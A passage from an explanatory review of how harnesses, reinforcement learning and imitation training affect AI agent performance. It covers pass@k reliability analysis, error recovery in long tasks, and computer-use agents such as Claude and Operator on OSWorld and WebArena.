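$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

a scale on which going from 94% to 95% counts almost five times as much as going from 50% to 51%. A regression on price and benchmark alone accounted for about 52% of the variation. They then added either the identity of the model or the identity of the harness, and the harness improved the fit more. In the most extreme cases, changing the harness gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the cost. By their estimate, the price of a given level of performance falls about tenfold a year through better algorithms, so the right harness could be worth two years of waiting.

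The effect of the harness often depended on the model. On GAIA, a specialist research harness helped some models and hurt others. On most of the benchmarks, the ranking of the models changed substantially with the harness. On a scientific programming benchmark, however, a harness that has the model debug its own code made every model cheaper to run and more accurate.

Gundlach and colleagues give several reasons for caution. Nearly all the comparisons are with one generalist harness, so if it is weak, the others will look good. Most specialist harnesses appear on only one benchmark, which makes it hard to separate the harness's effect from the benchmark's, and their designs may fit that benchmark too closely to work elsewhere. How much the model explains also depends on the sample. All 18 models were frontier models when they came out, and the model would have explained far more if the sample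 had included GPT-2. Holding price constant probably also removes some of the model's contribution, since stronger models tend to cost more.

### Three harnesses on GAIA

An experiment that keeps the tasks the same and changes only the harness avoids some of these problems. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, registered the hypotheses and analysis in advance, then ran five models in three harnesses on 139 GAIA questions, with three attempts at each. The first harness was a ReAct loop. The second divided the work among a planner, an actor with tools, and a rater that could send the answer back, with the same model in all three roles. In the third, the model wrote a plan without access to tools, then carried it out from a fresh prompt.

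The results for the 86 harder questions, without the attempts that a software defect spoiled, were:

| Model | ReAct loop | Planner, actor and rater | Plan, then execute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 84% | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 74% | 71% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 51% | 25% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69% | 75% | 86% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 78% | 82% |

Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the harness. Among the three Claude models, this was true on the easier questions, where the gaps were 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. It was not true on the harder questions, where Opus, the strongest of the three, had the largest gap, 28 points. GPT-5.5 varied by only 6 points, however, so not all strong models need elaborate harnesses.

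The ReAct loop used 22 tool calls per attempt on the harder questions, compared with 9 and 6 for the other two. When a tool call failed partway through, the model still reached the right answer 38% of the time in the ReAct loop, compared with 57% and 51% in the others.

The most serious of three flaws that limit this comparison is that the harnesses had different tools. The ReAct loop had a web browser but no search tool or text editor, while the other two harnesses had both a search tool and an editor. Opus's scores on the two harnesses with identical tools differed by only about 1 point, so its 28-point gap may be due largely to search rather than to planning or rating. Haiku's scores on those same two harnesses differed by 26 points and Gemini's by 11, so the structure of the loop clearly matters for some models.

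Starace also switched off reasoning for every model to control costs. People usually run these models with reasoning on, and a harness that forces the model to write a plan may replace some of the reasoning that was switched off.

The third flaw is the defect in which Anthropic's service began returning an error code that its own software library could not interpret. This ended 314 attempts, 242 of them on the harder questions, and all were by Claude models in the two structured harnesses. If these attempts count as failures, the gap for Opus falls from 28 points to 14. Leaving them out may err in the other direction, because the error arose after the software had trimmed old web links from the history. That happens in long attempts, which are probably harder.

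### What the tested models had already learned

Those who favour training reply that the models in all the recent studies had already learned to use tools or work as agents before anyone chose a harness. The leaderboard data that Gundlach and colleagues used include o3, which was trained to browse, and Starace's models are all newer than o3. An experiment that puts one trained model into several harnesses measures how much the harness matters to a trained model, but it cannot show that a harness would make up for a lack of such training.

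Anthropic credited much of its 49% score to the model. It wrote that the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet had better agentic abilities, which the tools and harness put to use. The model corrected itself more often than older models did, and it tried several different solutions instead of repeating the same mistake. In 2022, PaLM had got stuck repeating its mistakes in a loop of much the same design. The loop therefore cannot explain the change, though better general training could explain some of it.

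The reply is weaker against the older results. PaLM had not been trained as an agent when it completed 71% of the ALFWorld games, so a wrapper can get useful behaviour from a model without that training, at least in a simple simulated world and with examples close to the task.

Testing whether a harness can replace training requires running the same model with and without agentic training, each in both a simple and an elaborate harness. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, attempted something close to this with GPT-4 in 2024. *ReAct* contains a smaller version of the comparison, with imitation as the training. On HotpotQA, versions of PaLM with 8 and 62 billion parameters did worse with the ReAct prompt than with any of the three simpler prompts. After the models were fine-tuned on 3,000 successful trajectories, ReAct became the best of the four methods, and the 62-billion-parameter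 model beat every prompted version of the PaLM model nearly nine times its size.

Haiku showed a similar pattern in 2026, answering 46% of the easier GAIA questions correctly in the plain loop and 23% when it had to plan first and then execute. Davidson and colleagues also observed that larger models often benefit more from such techniques. This suggests that a harness does more to amplify a model's existing skill than to make up for missing skill.

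A developer who rents a frontier model in late 2026 may not care that it needed agentic training, since the rental price includes it. For that developer, the practical case for wrapping is that nobody needs to train the model again for a particular product. Training inside a proprietary harness could weaken that case. Gundlach and colleagues found exceptionally high scores for Claude models in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding harness. They speculate that Anthropic may improve the two together in a way that outsiders cannot copy, though their data cannot confirm this. METR compared Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex with more general harnesses in a separate test, published in February 2026. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, a good program around a capable model would still work, but the company that trained the model would have a head start in writing it.

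## The view that training mainly makes agents more reliable

A third view is that training on whole tasks raises scores but teaches a model little that is new. On this view, the base model (the model before reinforcement learning) could already solve most of the problems the trained model solves, only less often. If so, an agent's limits come mostly from its base model's earlier training.

### Measuring reach and reliability

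A test of this view needs both pass@1, which measures reliability, and pass@k, which measures reach. If a single attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and attempts are independent, pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$. Nobody knows $p$, so researchers make $n$ attempts, count the $c$ successes, and estimate pass@k as

$$1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The fraction is the share of possible groups of $k$ attempts that contain no success. Suppose an agent tries to repair the calendar program 10 times and succeeds twice. There are 120 ways to pick three of the 10, and 56 of them contain only failures, so the estimate of pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. Putting the observed rate of 20% into the simpler formula gives 49%, and estimates made that way are too low on average.

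Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, put no limit on the number of attempts when they define the capability boundary of a model $\pi$:

$$\mathcal{B}(\pi) = \{q : \lim_{k \to \infty} \text{pass@}k(q, \pi) > 0\}$$

Taken literally, this set would include every problem, because a language model normally gives every token some probability and so would write any solution given endless attempts. In practice, researchers stop at a fixed number of attempts, such as 64 or 1,024. With 64 attempts, a model that solves a problem once in 20 tries will succeed at least once 96% of the time, while a model that solves it once in 1,000 tries will do so only 6% of the time. The measured boundary is therefore a threshold on reliability, and a large enough gain in reliability looks the same as gaining the ability to solve new problems.

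### Where the base model catches up

The best-known evidence for this view comes from mathematics. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the final answer. The mathematics models had 7 to 32 billion parameters, and the team repeated the comparison on programming and visual problems.

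The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, one of the mathematics benchmarks, the largest base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In another training run, the success rate on the training problems with a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

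A likely reason is that the update makes rewarded tokens more probable and the alternatives less probable. The model can then lose a method that rarely works but is the only one that solves certain problems. Yue and colleagues found that training increased both the number of problems the model nearly always solved and the number it never solved, and reduced the number it solved occasionally.

A model with hundreds of attempts may guess the right number, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that each model had solved in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Guessing is even less likely to explain the programming results, because a program has to pass all its tests.

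Yue and colleagues also found that a model trained to imitate the written solutions of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, did solve more problems than its base model at every number of attempts, so pass@k can detect new ability. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) repeated their main finding with models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, and *The Invisible Leash* (2025) also concluded that the current recipe mostly preserves the range of problems a base model can solve.

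### Problems that the base model never solved

Later studies found exceptions. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked the problems that a base model had failed to solve in 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but a larger number of other problems stopped being solvable, so the total fell. Some of these changes would occur by chance even without training, since a problem that a model solves once in 500 attempts will show a success in only about 40% of samples of 256. But the study found that limiting updates to the hardest problems, those with no success in eight attempts, raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks, which is harder to attribute to chance.

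The clearest exceptions come from narrow, unfamiliar tasks. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a 4-billion-parameter model solved none of a family of problems called Manufactoria-HAS, even with 128 attempts at each. After multi-stage reinforcement learning on 742 such problems, it solved all 100 test problems. *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) trained an image-reading model to find its way through mazes. On the harder mazes, the base model solved none in up to 512 attempts, while the trained model solved about 10% of those with two turns.

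These results need not contradict Yue and colleagues. Pretraining data contains a great deal of mathematics and probably very little about Manufactoria, so further training can add more on Manufactoria. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes a rough consensus that training sharpens what a model can already do and may add new behaviour near the edge of its competence. The length of training may matter too. According to *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025), early training can narrow the range of problems a model can solve, and prolonged training can widen it.

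Nearly all of this evidence concerns problems that a model answers in one response. An agent receives new information as it works, and Yue and colleagues suggested that training over many turns might overcome the limit they found.

### The same comparison with a search tool

Zhai and colleagues ran this comparison on agents. They placed Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, in a ReAct loop with one search tool. They then trained one copy with GRPO and another with SFT on the same 200 HotpotQA questions. Each model made 64 attempts at each of 300 test problems: 100 mathematics problems without the tool, 100 comparison questions that need two separate searches, and 100 "bridge" questions in which the second search depends on the first.

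An agent's attempts can vary in depth as well as in number, so the researchers measured PASS@(k,T), the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds when each may use the tool at most $T$ times. For example, suppose an agent must find the nationality of a film's director. The first search finds the director's name, and the second uses that name to find the nationality. Extra attempts with only one search each cannot replace the second search, because each attempt starts without the name found in earlier ones.

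The measurements show this effect, though it is smaller than the example suggests. With 64 attempts per question, the base model solved 67 of the 100 bridge questions at least once when allowed one search per attempt, and 76 when allowed two. Going from 32 to 64 one-search attempts added only 2.4 percentage points, whereas allowing a second search at 32 attempts added 7. One search was often enough, probably because each question came with just ten paragraphs, two of them relevant, so a single search could often find the paragraph with the answer.

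Depth is also something a wrapper can supply. Letting an agent search five times instead of once is a setting in the harness, and both the base model and the GRPO model gained little after the second search. The value of extra rounds is therefore an argument for running a loop, with or without training. The case for training has to come from comparing the models at the same depth. With up to five searches, they solved these shares of the bridge questions:

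| Attempts | Base model | After GRPO | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.3% | 33.5% | 27.4% |
| 4 | 53.5% | 54.1% | 48.9% |
| 16 | 67.5% | 69.0% | 64.1% |
| 64 | 77.0% | 81.0% | 73.0% |

The GRPO model was slightly less reliable than the base model on a single attempt but moved ahead as attempts increased, the reverse of the pattern in mathematics. Within 64 attempts, it solved five questions that the base model did not and missed one that the base model solved. The SFT model solved three that the base model did not and missed seven that it did. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expands what an agent can do on tasks whose steps build on one another.

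### What a gain of five questions can show

The numbers are too small to support that conclusion. If training had made no difference, each of the six questions that only one of the two models solved would be equally likely to be solved by either one, and a split at least as uneven as 5 to 1 would occur about 22% of the time. For the 3-to-7 split between SFT and the base model, the figure is 34%. The comparison between the two trained models is stronger evidence. GRPO solved nine questions that SFT did not, and SFT solved one that GRPO did not, a split that would occur by chance about 2% of the time. The study therefore gives fair evidence that GRPO left this model able to solve more questions than SFT did, but only weak evidence that GRPO left it able to solve more than the base model could.

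Sixty-four attempts are also too few to show that a model cannot solve a question. A model that solves a question 2% of the time will miss it in all 64 attempts 27% of the time. Two identical copies of that model would differ on 40% of such questions, with one finding a solution and the other not. The mathematics problems give an idea of how large these chance differences can be. Neither model had trained on mathematics, yet the SFT model gained five problems and lost none.

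Zhai and colleagues checked for noise by resampling their results. For GRPO on the bridge questions, this gave ranges of 2 to 8 questions gained and 1 to 5 lost, which overlap. The procedure also treats a question as impossible for a model if none of its 64 attempts succeeded, so it cannot correct for solutions those attempts missed by chance.

The researchers' explanation of the gain fits the reliability view rather well. On the five gained questions, the base model usually found the first relevant paragraph but failed to turn it into the right second search. The GRPO model made searches that were also likely under the base model, but used the results better. The researchers describe this as reweighting strategies the base model already had. By their strict definition, such questions were already inside the boundary, and training made rare solutions common enough to appear in 64 attempts.

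SFT may have left the model unable to answer some questions because it made the attempts too similar. Over 64 attempts at a question, the base model produced 40 different sequences of searches on average, the GRPO model 46 and the SFT model 15. The SFT examples all followed one of two templates that the researchers had built from the dataset's annotations, so this result may not apply to imitation in general. The model that imitated DeepSeek-R1 learned from much richer examples, and the range of questions it could answer grew.

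A larger study better supports the claim about reach. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on tool calling, database queries, programming, terminal work and FrozenLake, a game in which the agent crosses a grid to reach a goal. The trained models stayed ahead of their base models as the number of attempts increased, up to 128, and the result held for three reinforcement learning algorithms. So on agent tasks, unlike in mathematics, the base model does not seem to catch up, at least among small models and within a practical number of attempts.

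### How reliable steps become long tasks

Such a result is possible even if training improves nothing but reliability, because a long task multiplies small differences. If an agent gets each step right with probability $p$, and no error can be repaired, it completes $t$ steps with probability $p^t$. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to find the task length $H$ at which the success rate falls to $s$:

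$$H_s(p) \approx \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

| Success per step | Success over 50 steps | Length at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 8% | 14 steps |
| 99% | 61% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 95% | 693 steps |

An agent that gets 95% of its steps right needs someone to check its work every few steps. One that gets 99.9% right can usually work through several hundred steps alone. Most people would call this a difference in autonomy, even though the second agent may have no knowledge that the first lacks.

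The same arithmetic affects how to interpret pass@k. On a task of 200 steps, an agent with 95% success per step completes about one attempt in 28,500, so 64 attempts will almost certainly all fail. At 99% per step, it completes 13% of attempts, and 64 attempts will almost certainly include a success. Measured by pass@64, the task is now within the agent's abilities, although the only change is that the agent makes fewer slips. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) similarly argues that training a model on small reasoning steps it can already do lets it build long chains that the base model did not produce.

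Zhu and colleagues found signs of this in agents. On terminal tasks, the base model assigned nearly as much probability to the trained model's individual actions as to its own. But it was very unlikely to produce the trained model's successful trajectories in full, and assigned them far less probability than the trained model did.

Both sides of the dispute can therefore be right. Training may mainly make each step more reliable, yet that can let an agent complete a task of several hundred steps that it would otherwise never finish. On a task of one or two steps, better reliability mostly reduces the number of attempts needed.

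### What happens after a mistake

The formula assumes that every step is equally hard, that errors are independent, and that a single error ruins the task, none of which is quite true of language models.

Sinha and colleagues tested the assumption about errors by giving models a list of words with a number attached to each, naming one word per turn, and asking for a running total. Qwen3-32B, an open model answering without written reasoning, was almost perfect on the first turn, but its chance of having made no mistake fell below 50% within 15 turns. The researchers then planted wrong totals in the record of earlier turns. The more errors a model's history contained, the more new ones it made. Models that reason before answering did not have this problem. Much of that improvement may come from training models to reason, without any agentic training.

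An agent that can recover from its mistakes completes more long tasks. Suppose it makes a mistake on 5% of steps but notices and repairs four out of five of those mistakes. Only 1% of steps then do lasting damage, so if the repairs add no steps, the agent completes a 50-step task 61% of the time instead of 8%. Cutting the error rate from 5% to 1% would have the same effect.

Zhu and colleagues found that training helped agents recover from mistakes. They put the base model and the trained model in the same situations and scored each model's next action. In FrozenLake, the trained model's action was better in only 42.8% of situations. After the researchers inserted a wrong move, it was better in 65.7%, and the trained model went on to reach the goal 51.3% of the time, against 38.6% for the base model. Programming tasks showed the same pattern. In these experiments, the agents became more reliable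 over a whole task because they recovered better from mistakes. Their ordinary steps did not become more accurate, so a rising $p$ does not explain the improvement.

Evidence from larger models is less direct. METR times people on software and research tasks and estimates how long a task can be before a model's success rate drops to 50%. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) showed that a constant chance of failure per minute of human working time fitted METR's results about as well as METR's own curve. Each agent would then have a half-life. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks, and would reach 90% success on tasks of about nine minutes. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

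A constant failure rate does not fit the data well. It predicts that the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time is about a third of the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time, but METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that the fraction was between a sixth and a quarter. Ord has since withdrawn the hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, and now thinks the failure rate falls as an agent gets further into a task.

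That revision may also be mistaken. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve even if the failure rate within each task is constant or rising. Hard tasks cause many of the early failures, so the agent's failure rate appears to fall over time. Repeated runs of the same task can help separate the two explanations. In METR's data, they gave no clear evidence of a falling rate within tasks for any model, though this analysis rests on assumptions that the data cannot verify. Success curves are therefore weak evidence about whether frontier agents recover from their mistakes, and inserting errors on purpose, as Zhu and colleagues did, is a better test.

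### When retries can replace training

Retrying until an attempt passes a check achieves pass@k only if the checker always recognises a correct result. Real checkers make mistakes, and these matter most when the agent is usually wrong. Suppose the checker accepts every correct result and wrongly accepts a share $f$ of the bad ones. If the wrapper retries until something passes, the chance that the accepted result is correct is

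$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)f}.$$

If an agent repairs the calendar bug in 10% of attempts and the checker passes 5% of bad repairs, a repair that passes has a 69% chance of being correct. Allowing more attempts does not raise this chance, because the wrapper stops at the first repair that passes. If training raises the agent's success rate to 90%, the chance rises to 99% with the same checker.

Retries also help less than they would if attempts were independent, because an agent tends to fail on the same problems. In the experiment by Zhai and colleagues, the base model answered 36.3% of bridge questions correctly on one attempt. If every question had been equally hard, four attempts would have solved 84% of them, but they solved only 53.5%. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected from independent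 runs.

Checking each step is much more efficient than checking finished tasks. An agent with 95% success per step needs 29 attempts at a 50-step task for a 90% chance of completing it at least once. If the wrapper could spot each bad step, undo it and allow one more independent try, the agent would complete the task 88% of the time in a single run, with about 5% more steps. A compiler or a test suite can sometimes do this checking, but most agent tasks have no checker that exact. Zhu and colleagues tried scoring individual steps with GPT-5.6 Sol during training, and found that even this strong model could not score them well on every kind of task.

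Retrying also requires that failed attempts have no lasting effect. A wrapper can let the agent work on ten copies of the calendar program, discard the nine it damages and keep the tenth. It cannot do this with a bank transfer, an email to a customer or a deletion from a live database. An agent that tries ten times to pay a bill may pay it ten times. For these actions only the first attempt counts, so pass@1 is the relevant measure, however high pass@64 is.

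Training does not always solve this problem either. The advantage that Zhu and colleagues measured came largely from recovering after errors, and it shrank or disappeared when they allowed fewer turns. With all 70 moves in FrozenLake, the trained 8-billion-parameter model reached the goal at least once in eight attempts on 78.0% of maps, compared with 58.5% for its base model. With a quarter of the moves, the trained model reached it on 31.9% of maps and the base model on 34.0%. A model trained where mistakes have few consequences may learn to rely on being able to correct them.

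Varying the number of moves allowed during training reduced this weakness. The result rose to 40.8% with a quarter of the moves and was 79.6% with all of them. Requiring a person to approve payments and deletions stops some bad attempts, but it doesn't make the agent more likely to propose the right action.

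## Agents trained to operate a screen: Claude's computer use and Operator

Operating a computer through its screen is a demanding test of both ways of building an agent, because a task can take dozens of clicks, each click has to land in the right place, and some clicks, such as one that places an order, can't be undone. Anthropic released a model trained for this work in October 2024, and OpenAI followed in January 2025. Other developers have since trained open models and built wrappers for the same benchmarks, which makes some comparisons possible.

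### From screenshot to click

Suppose a user asks an agent to export a letter as a PDF. The harness takes a screenshot and sends it to the model with the request. The model writes that the export command is probably in the File menu, then writes an action, such as a click 34 pixels from the left edge of the screen and 52 from the top. The harness moves a virtual mouse there, clicks, and takes a new screenshot, which shows the open menu. The model uses this screenshot to choose its next target. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) describes this cycle of looking, reasoning and acting in Operator, the company's web agent. The cycle continues until the model signals that it has finished or needs the user, for example to enter a password.

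The agent sees nothing between screenshots, so it can miss a notification that appears only briefly. But working from screenshots also lets it use any program made for people, without needing an API.

An ordinary chat model can usually describe a screenshot well, but clicking a button also requires knowing precisely where it is. On a screen 800 pixels high, a menu entry 20 pixels high takes up 2.5% of the height, so a small error selects the wrong entry. These errors add up over a task with many clicks.

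Some harnesses avoid the problem by giving the model the accessibility tree, a text list of the buttons and fields on the screen. The model can then choose an item by name, but only in programs that provide a good list.

### Counting pixels

Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* describes training an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet to count how many pixels the cursor had to move, across and down, to reach its target. Anthropic calls this training critical and compares the difficulty to the trouble models often have counting the A's in "banana". Claude trained on a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor. For safety reasons, it had no internet access during training.

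The researchers were surprised at how quickly Claude could use other software after little practice. It also corrected itself and retried when it met an obstacle. Anthropic did not say how much of the training was imitation and how much was reinforcement learning, so these results are evidence for training on computer use but not for end-to-end training in particular.

On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, Claude scored 14.9% from screenshots alone, while the next best model working the same way scored 7.7%. Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum* reports that the same model reached 22% with an improved prompt and a limit of 50 steps per task instead of 15. Those two changes to the harness added 7.1 points, about as much as Claude's lead over the next best model. Most of the improvement came in office, everyday and professional software. On tasks that involved several programs, the score rose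 only from 7.9% to 10.9%.

Anthropic concluded that learning to operate a computer mostly makes a model's existing abilities easier to use and adds little to them. It made this argument to explain why the new model did not need stricter safeguards, but the argument also bears on what training adds. If Claude already knew how to export a letter and only lacked the ability to aim a mouse, a little training on aiming should make a large difference. A wrapper that did the aiming for the model should then work nearly as well as training the model. Developers tested such a wrapper in 2025.

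### Operator's model and its rivals

OpenAI trained more extensively. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* describes the Computer-Using Agent, the model behind Operator, as a combination of GPT-4o's vision with advanced reasoning through reinforcement learning. OpenAI reported these results in January 2025:

| Benchmark | Operator's model | Best earlier screen-based agent | Best earlier browser agent | People |
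|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 38.1% | 22.0% | none | 72.4% |
| WebArena | 58.1% | 36.2% | 57.1% | 78.2% |
| WebVoyager | 87.0% | 56.0% | 87.0% | none |

WebArena uses working copies of websites, including a shop, a forum and a code-hosting site. WebVoyager uses live websites such as Amazon and Google Maps, and most of its tasks are relatively simple.

Operator's model scored far higher than other agents that worked from the screen. On the web, however, specialised browser agents had already come within a point of it on one benchmark and equalled it on the other. An agent built only for browsing can often read a page's underlying code and select a link by name, so it doesn't have to work out where on the screen to click. Agents therefore did not need to work from the screen to reach this level on the web. OpenAI did not name the browser agents, so its table doesn't show whether they were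 wrapped chat models or had agentic training of their own. The clearest advantage of Operator's model was that the same skill also worked on a desktop, where the table lists no browser agents.

The test conditions also make the gaps less certain. The 22.0% for OSWorld matches Claude's score with 50 steps, while *CUA eval extra information* (OpenAI, 2025) lists a default limit of 200 steps for OpenAI's model. On WebArena, OpenAI added tips for individual websites to the prompt, such as which menu of the shop's admin page produces reports. People usually associate this kind of knowledge with wrappers. OpenAI gave no tips on WebVoyager, but it removed 35 broken tasks and warned that earlier results might not be directly comparable, since they came from other dates and other selections of tasks.

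The step limit probably explains only part of Operator's lead on OSWorld. The benchmark's maintainers later published a revised version, OSWorld-Verified, and Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces their official results. Operator's first model scored 26.0% on the revised version with 15 steps, 31.3% with 50 and 30.5% with 100.

### Ten attempts at the same task

OpenAI also ran Operator ten times on each of several requests it chose to illustrate the agent's strengths and weaknesses. Repeated trials help distinguish tasks an agent can't do from tasks it does unreliably.

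| Request | Successes in 10 attempts |
|---|---|
| Create a grocery list in the to-do app Todoist | 10 |
| Build a playlist of popular 1990s songs on Spotify | 10 |
| Find an energy-efficient townhouse in Seattle on Redfin | 3 |
| Find a concert hall on Tagvenue | 3 |
| The same search, with more detailed times and a hint to use the filters | 8 |
| Enter and format text in an unfamiliar HTML editor | 4 |

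The model completed every task in the table at least three times, so its failures on these tasks reflect unreliability rather than a lack of capability. By the pass@k estimate, three attempts at the townhouse search would include at least one success 71% of the time.

The concert hall searches suggest that one cause was that the model did not reliably use the website's filters, even though it could already operate them. A one-sentence hint in the prompt may have been enough to fix that, without any training. But with ten attempts at each version, a difference this large would occur by chance about 7% of the time. The version with the hint also stated the hours more precisely, which could explain some of the difference.

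The failures with the HTML editor are closer to a missing skill. OpenAI reports that the model often proceeds by trial and error and takes inefficient actions on interfaces it rarely used in training. It was also imprecise at editing text on any interface, so unfamiliarity may not have caused all six.

OpenAI's result doesn't necessarily conflict with Anthropic's report that Claude learned quickly from a calculator and a text editor. Anthropic was describing how soon Claude could use new software at all, while OpenAI was describing how often a more capable agent succeeded on a particular page. Claude still failed most tasks on OSWorld, where it scored 14.9%. A model can learn what menus and buttons do from a few programs and still need practice or a hint to use an unfamiliar program reliably.

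### A better reasoner and a separate pointer

In May 2025, OpenAI replaced the GPT-4o-based model in Operator with one based on o3, its reasoning model (OpenAI, 2025). The new model had also been trained specifically to operate computer interfaces, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Operator Agent gets o3 upgrade for more precise browser control*. OpenAI merged Operator into ChatGPT agent a few months later.

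VentureBeat reports that the score on OSWorld rose from 38.1% to 42.9%. OpenAI thought the true gain might be closer to 20 points because of limitations in the automatic grading. On WebArena, the new model scored 62.9%, compared with 48.1% for the old one. OpenAI had reported 58.1% for the old model in January, so the gain was either 14.8 or 4.8 points, depending on which earlier figure is right.

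A more informative comparison uses o3 without this special training. Yutori lists plain o3 at 23.0% on OSWorld-Verified with 100 steps. The leaderboard also includes a wrapper in which o3 decides what to click and Jedi-7B, a small model trained to turn descriptions of things on the screen into coordinates, locates it.

| Steps allowed | o3 alone | o3 with Jedi-7B | Operator's first model |
|---|---|---|---|
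| 15 | 9.1% | 42.4% | 26.0% |
| 50 | 17.2% | 50.6% | 31.3% |
| 100 | 23.0% | 51.0% | 30.5% |

Supplying the position of each click more than doubled o3's score at 100 steps and more than quadrupled it at 15. This strongly supports Anthropic's view. o3 already had the knowledge to do many of these tasks but couldn't use it because it clicked inaccurately.

The wrapper helped a weaker model less. *COMPUTERRL* (Lai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists GPT-4o with Jedi-7B at 29.3% on OSWorld-Verified, about 22 points below the best result for o3 with the same helper. Operator's first model, which OpenAI built from GPT-4o by reinforcement learning, scored only slightly higher, at 31.3%. The gap was wider on the original OSWorld, where GPT-4o with Jedi-7B scored 27.0% and Operator's model scored 38.1%, though OpenAI ran its own test with a generous step limit.

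These comparisons suggest that a developer could get much of Operator's early performance without training a model on whole tasks. But the wrapped system still relied on training, since Jedi-7B had been trained in pointing and o3 had already learned to browse with tools. The o3 version of Operator does not appear in the OSWorld-Verified results, so its 42.9% on the original benchmark doesn't show whether OpenAI's training or the wrapper made better use of o3. Between the two versions of the benchmark, the score of Operator's first model fell from 38.1% to 31.3%, while Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 30.7% to 43.9%.

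### Measuring the stages of training

OpenAI and Anthropic did not publish scores for each stage of their training. Lai and colleagues, at Tsinghua University and the Chinese company Zhipu AI, published such scores for Qwen2.5-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters.

Their harness lets the agent mix clicks with direct commands to a program. A language model writes the code for these commands from examples of tasks users want done. For example, an agent can change a range of spreadsheet cells with one command instead of many clicks. Adding the commands raised GPT-4o's score on OSWorld from 11.2% to 26.2% without additional training. The score rose by the most percentage points on professional software, from 14.3% to 41.6%, and rose from 6.2% to 27.9% on office software.

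The researchers then trained the Qwen model inside this harness:

| Stage | OSWorld overall | Tasks across several programs |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15.2% | 3.3% |
| Imitation of successful trajectories | 31.9% | 10.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 42.0% | 16.1% |
| Imitation of its own varied successes | 41.5% | 18.9% |
| More reinforcement learning | 45.8% | 27.2% |

The first round of imitation added 16.7 points, and everything after it added 13.9. The commands had added 15.0 points for GPT-4o, so a better interface, imitation and reinforcement learning each contributed a similar amount. The gains from training were in addition to a harness that already had the commands.

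The second imitation stage was meant to restore variety to the model's attempts, which had become more alike during the first round of reinforcement learning as progress stalled. The researchers collected successful attempts from different points in training and had the model imitate them. The overall score hardly changed, but the attempts became more varied, and a second round of reinforcement learning produced further gains. This is a practical way to counter the narrowing that Yue and colleagues found in mathematics, where training made rare but useful methods disappear.

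The success rate on tasks that span several programs rose the most in relative terms, from 3.3% to 27.2%. These tasks usually need more steps, and small improvements in reliability compound with each step. Lai and colleagues did not measure pass@k at each stage, so we can't tell from their results whether the untrained model could have completed the same tasks with enough attempts. The 9-billion-parameter version of their agent that reached the leaderboard in August 2025 also used direct commands and had access to the accessibility tree, so its result doesn't measure screen control alone.

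### Practice on 94 imitation websites

Operator's difficulty with the HTML editor suggests that training on more kinds of software would help, but every training task needs a working program, a starting state and a reliable way to score the result. In *CUA-GYM*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) used coding agents to produce all three. One agent builds the starting state and a correct finished state. Another agent, which cannot see the first agent's scripts, writes the scoring program from the task description and the two states. Both agents revise their work until the scoring program correctly distinguishes the two states. A stronger model then attempts each task, which helps remove impossible or badly worded ones.

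This process produced 32,112 tasks in 110 environments (16 desktop programs and 94 imitations of web applications). The researchers first trained two open models from the Qwen3.5 family to imitate successful runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6, then used 10,858 of the tasks to train them with reinforcement learning.

| Model | OSWorld-Verified before | After | WebArena before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
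| Qwen3.5, 35 billion parameters | 54.5% | 62.1% | 40.8% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion parameters | 62.2% | 72.6% | 54.0% | 56.0% |

The smaller model caught up with the untrained version of a model more than ten times its size. Imitation seems to have contributed little, since the smaller model scored about 53% after the warm-up, slightly below its starting score. Imitation had doubled the score for Lai and colleagues. The difference is probably because Qwen3.5 could already operate a screen well, while Qwen2.5 had to learn the basics.

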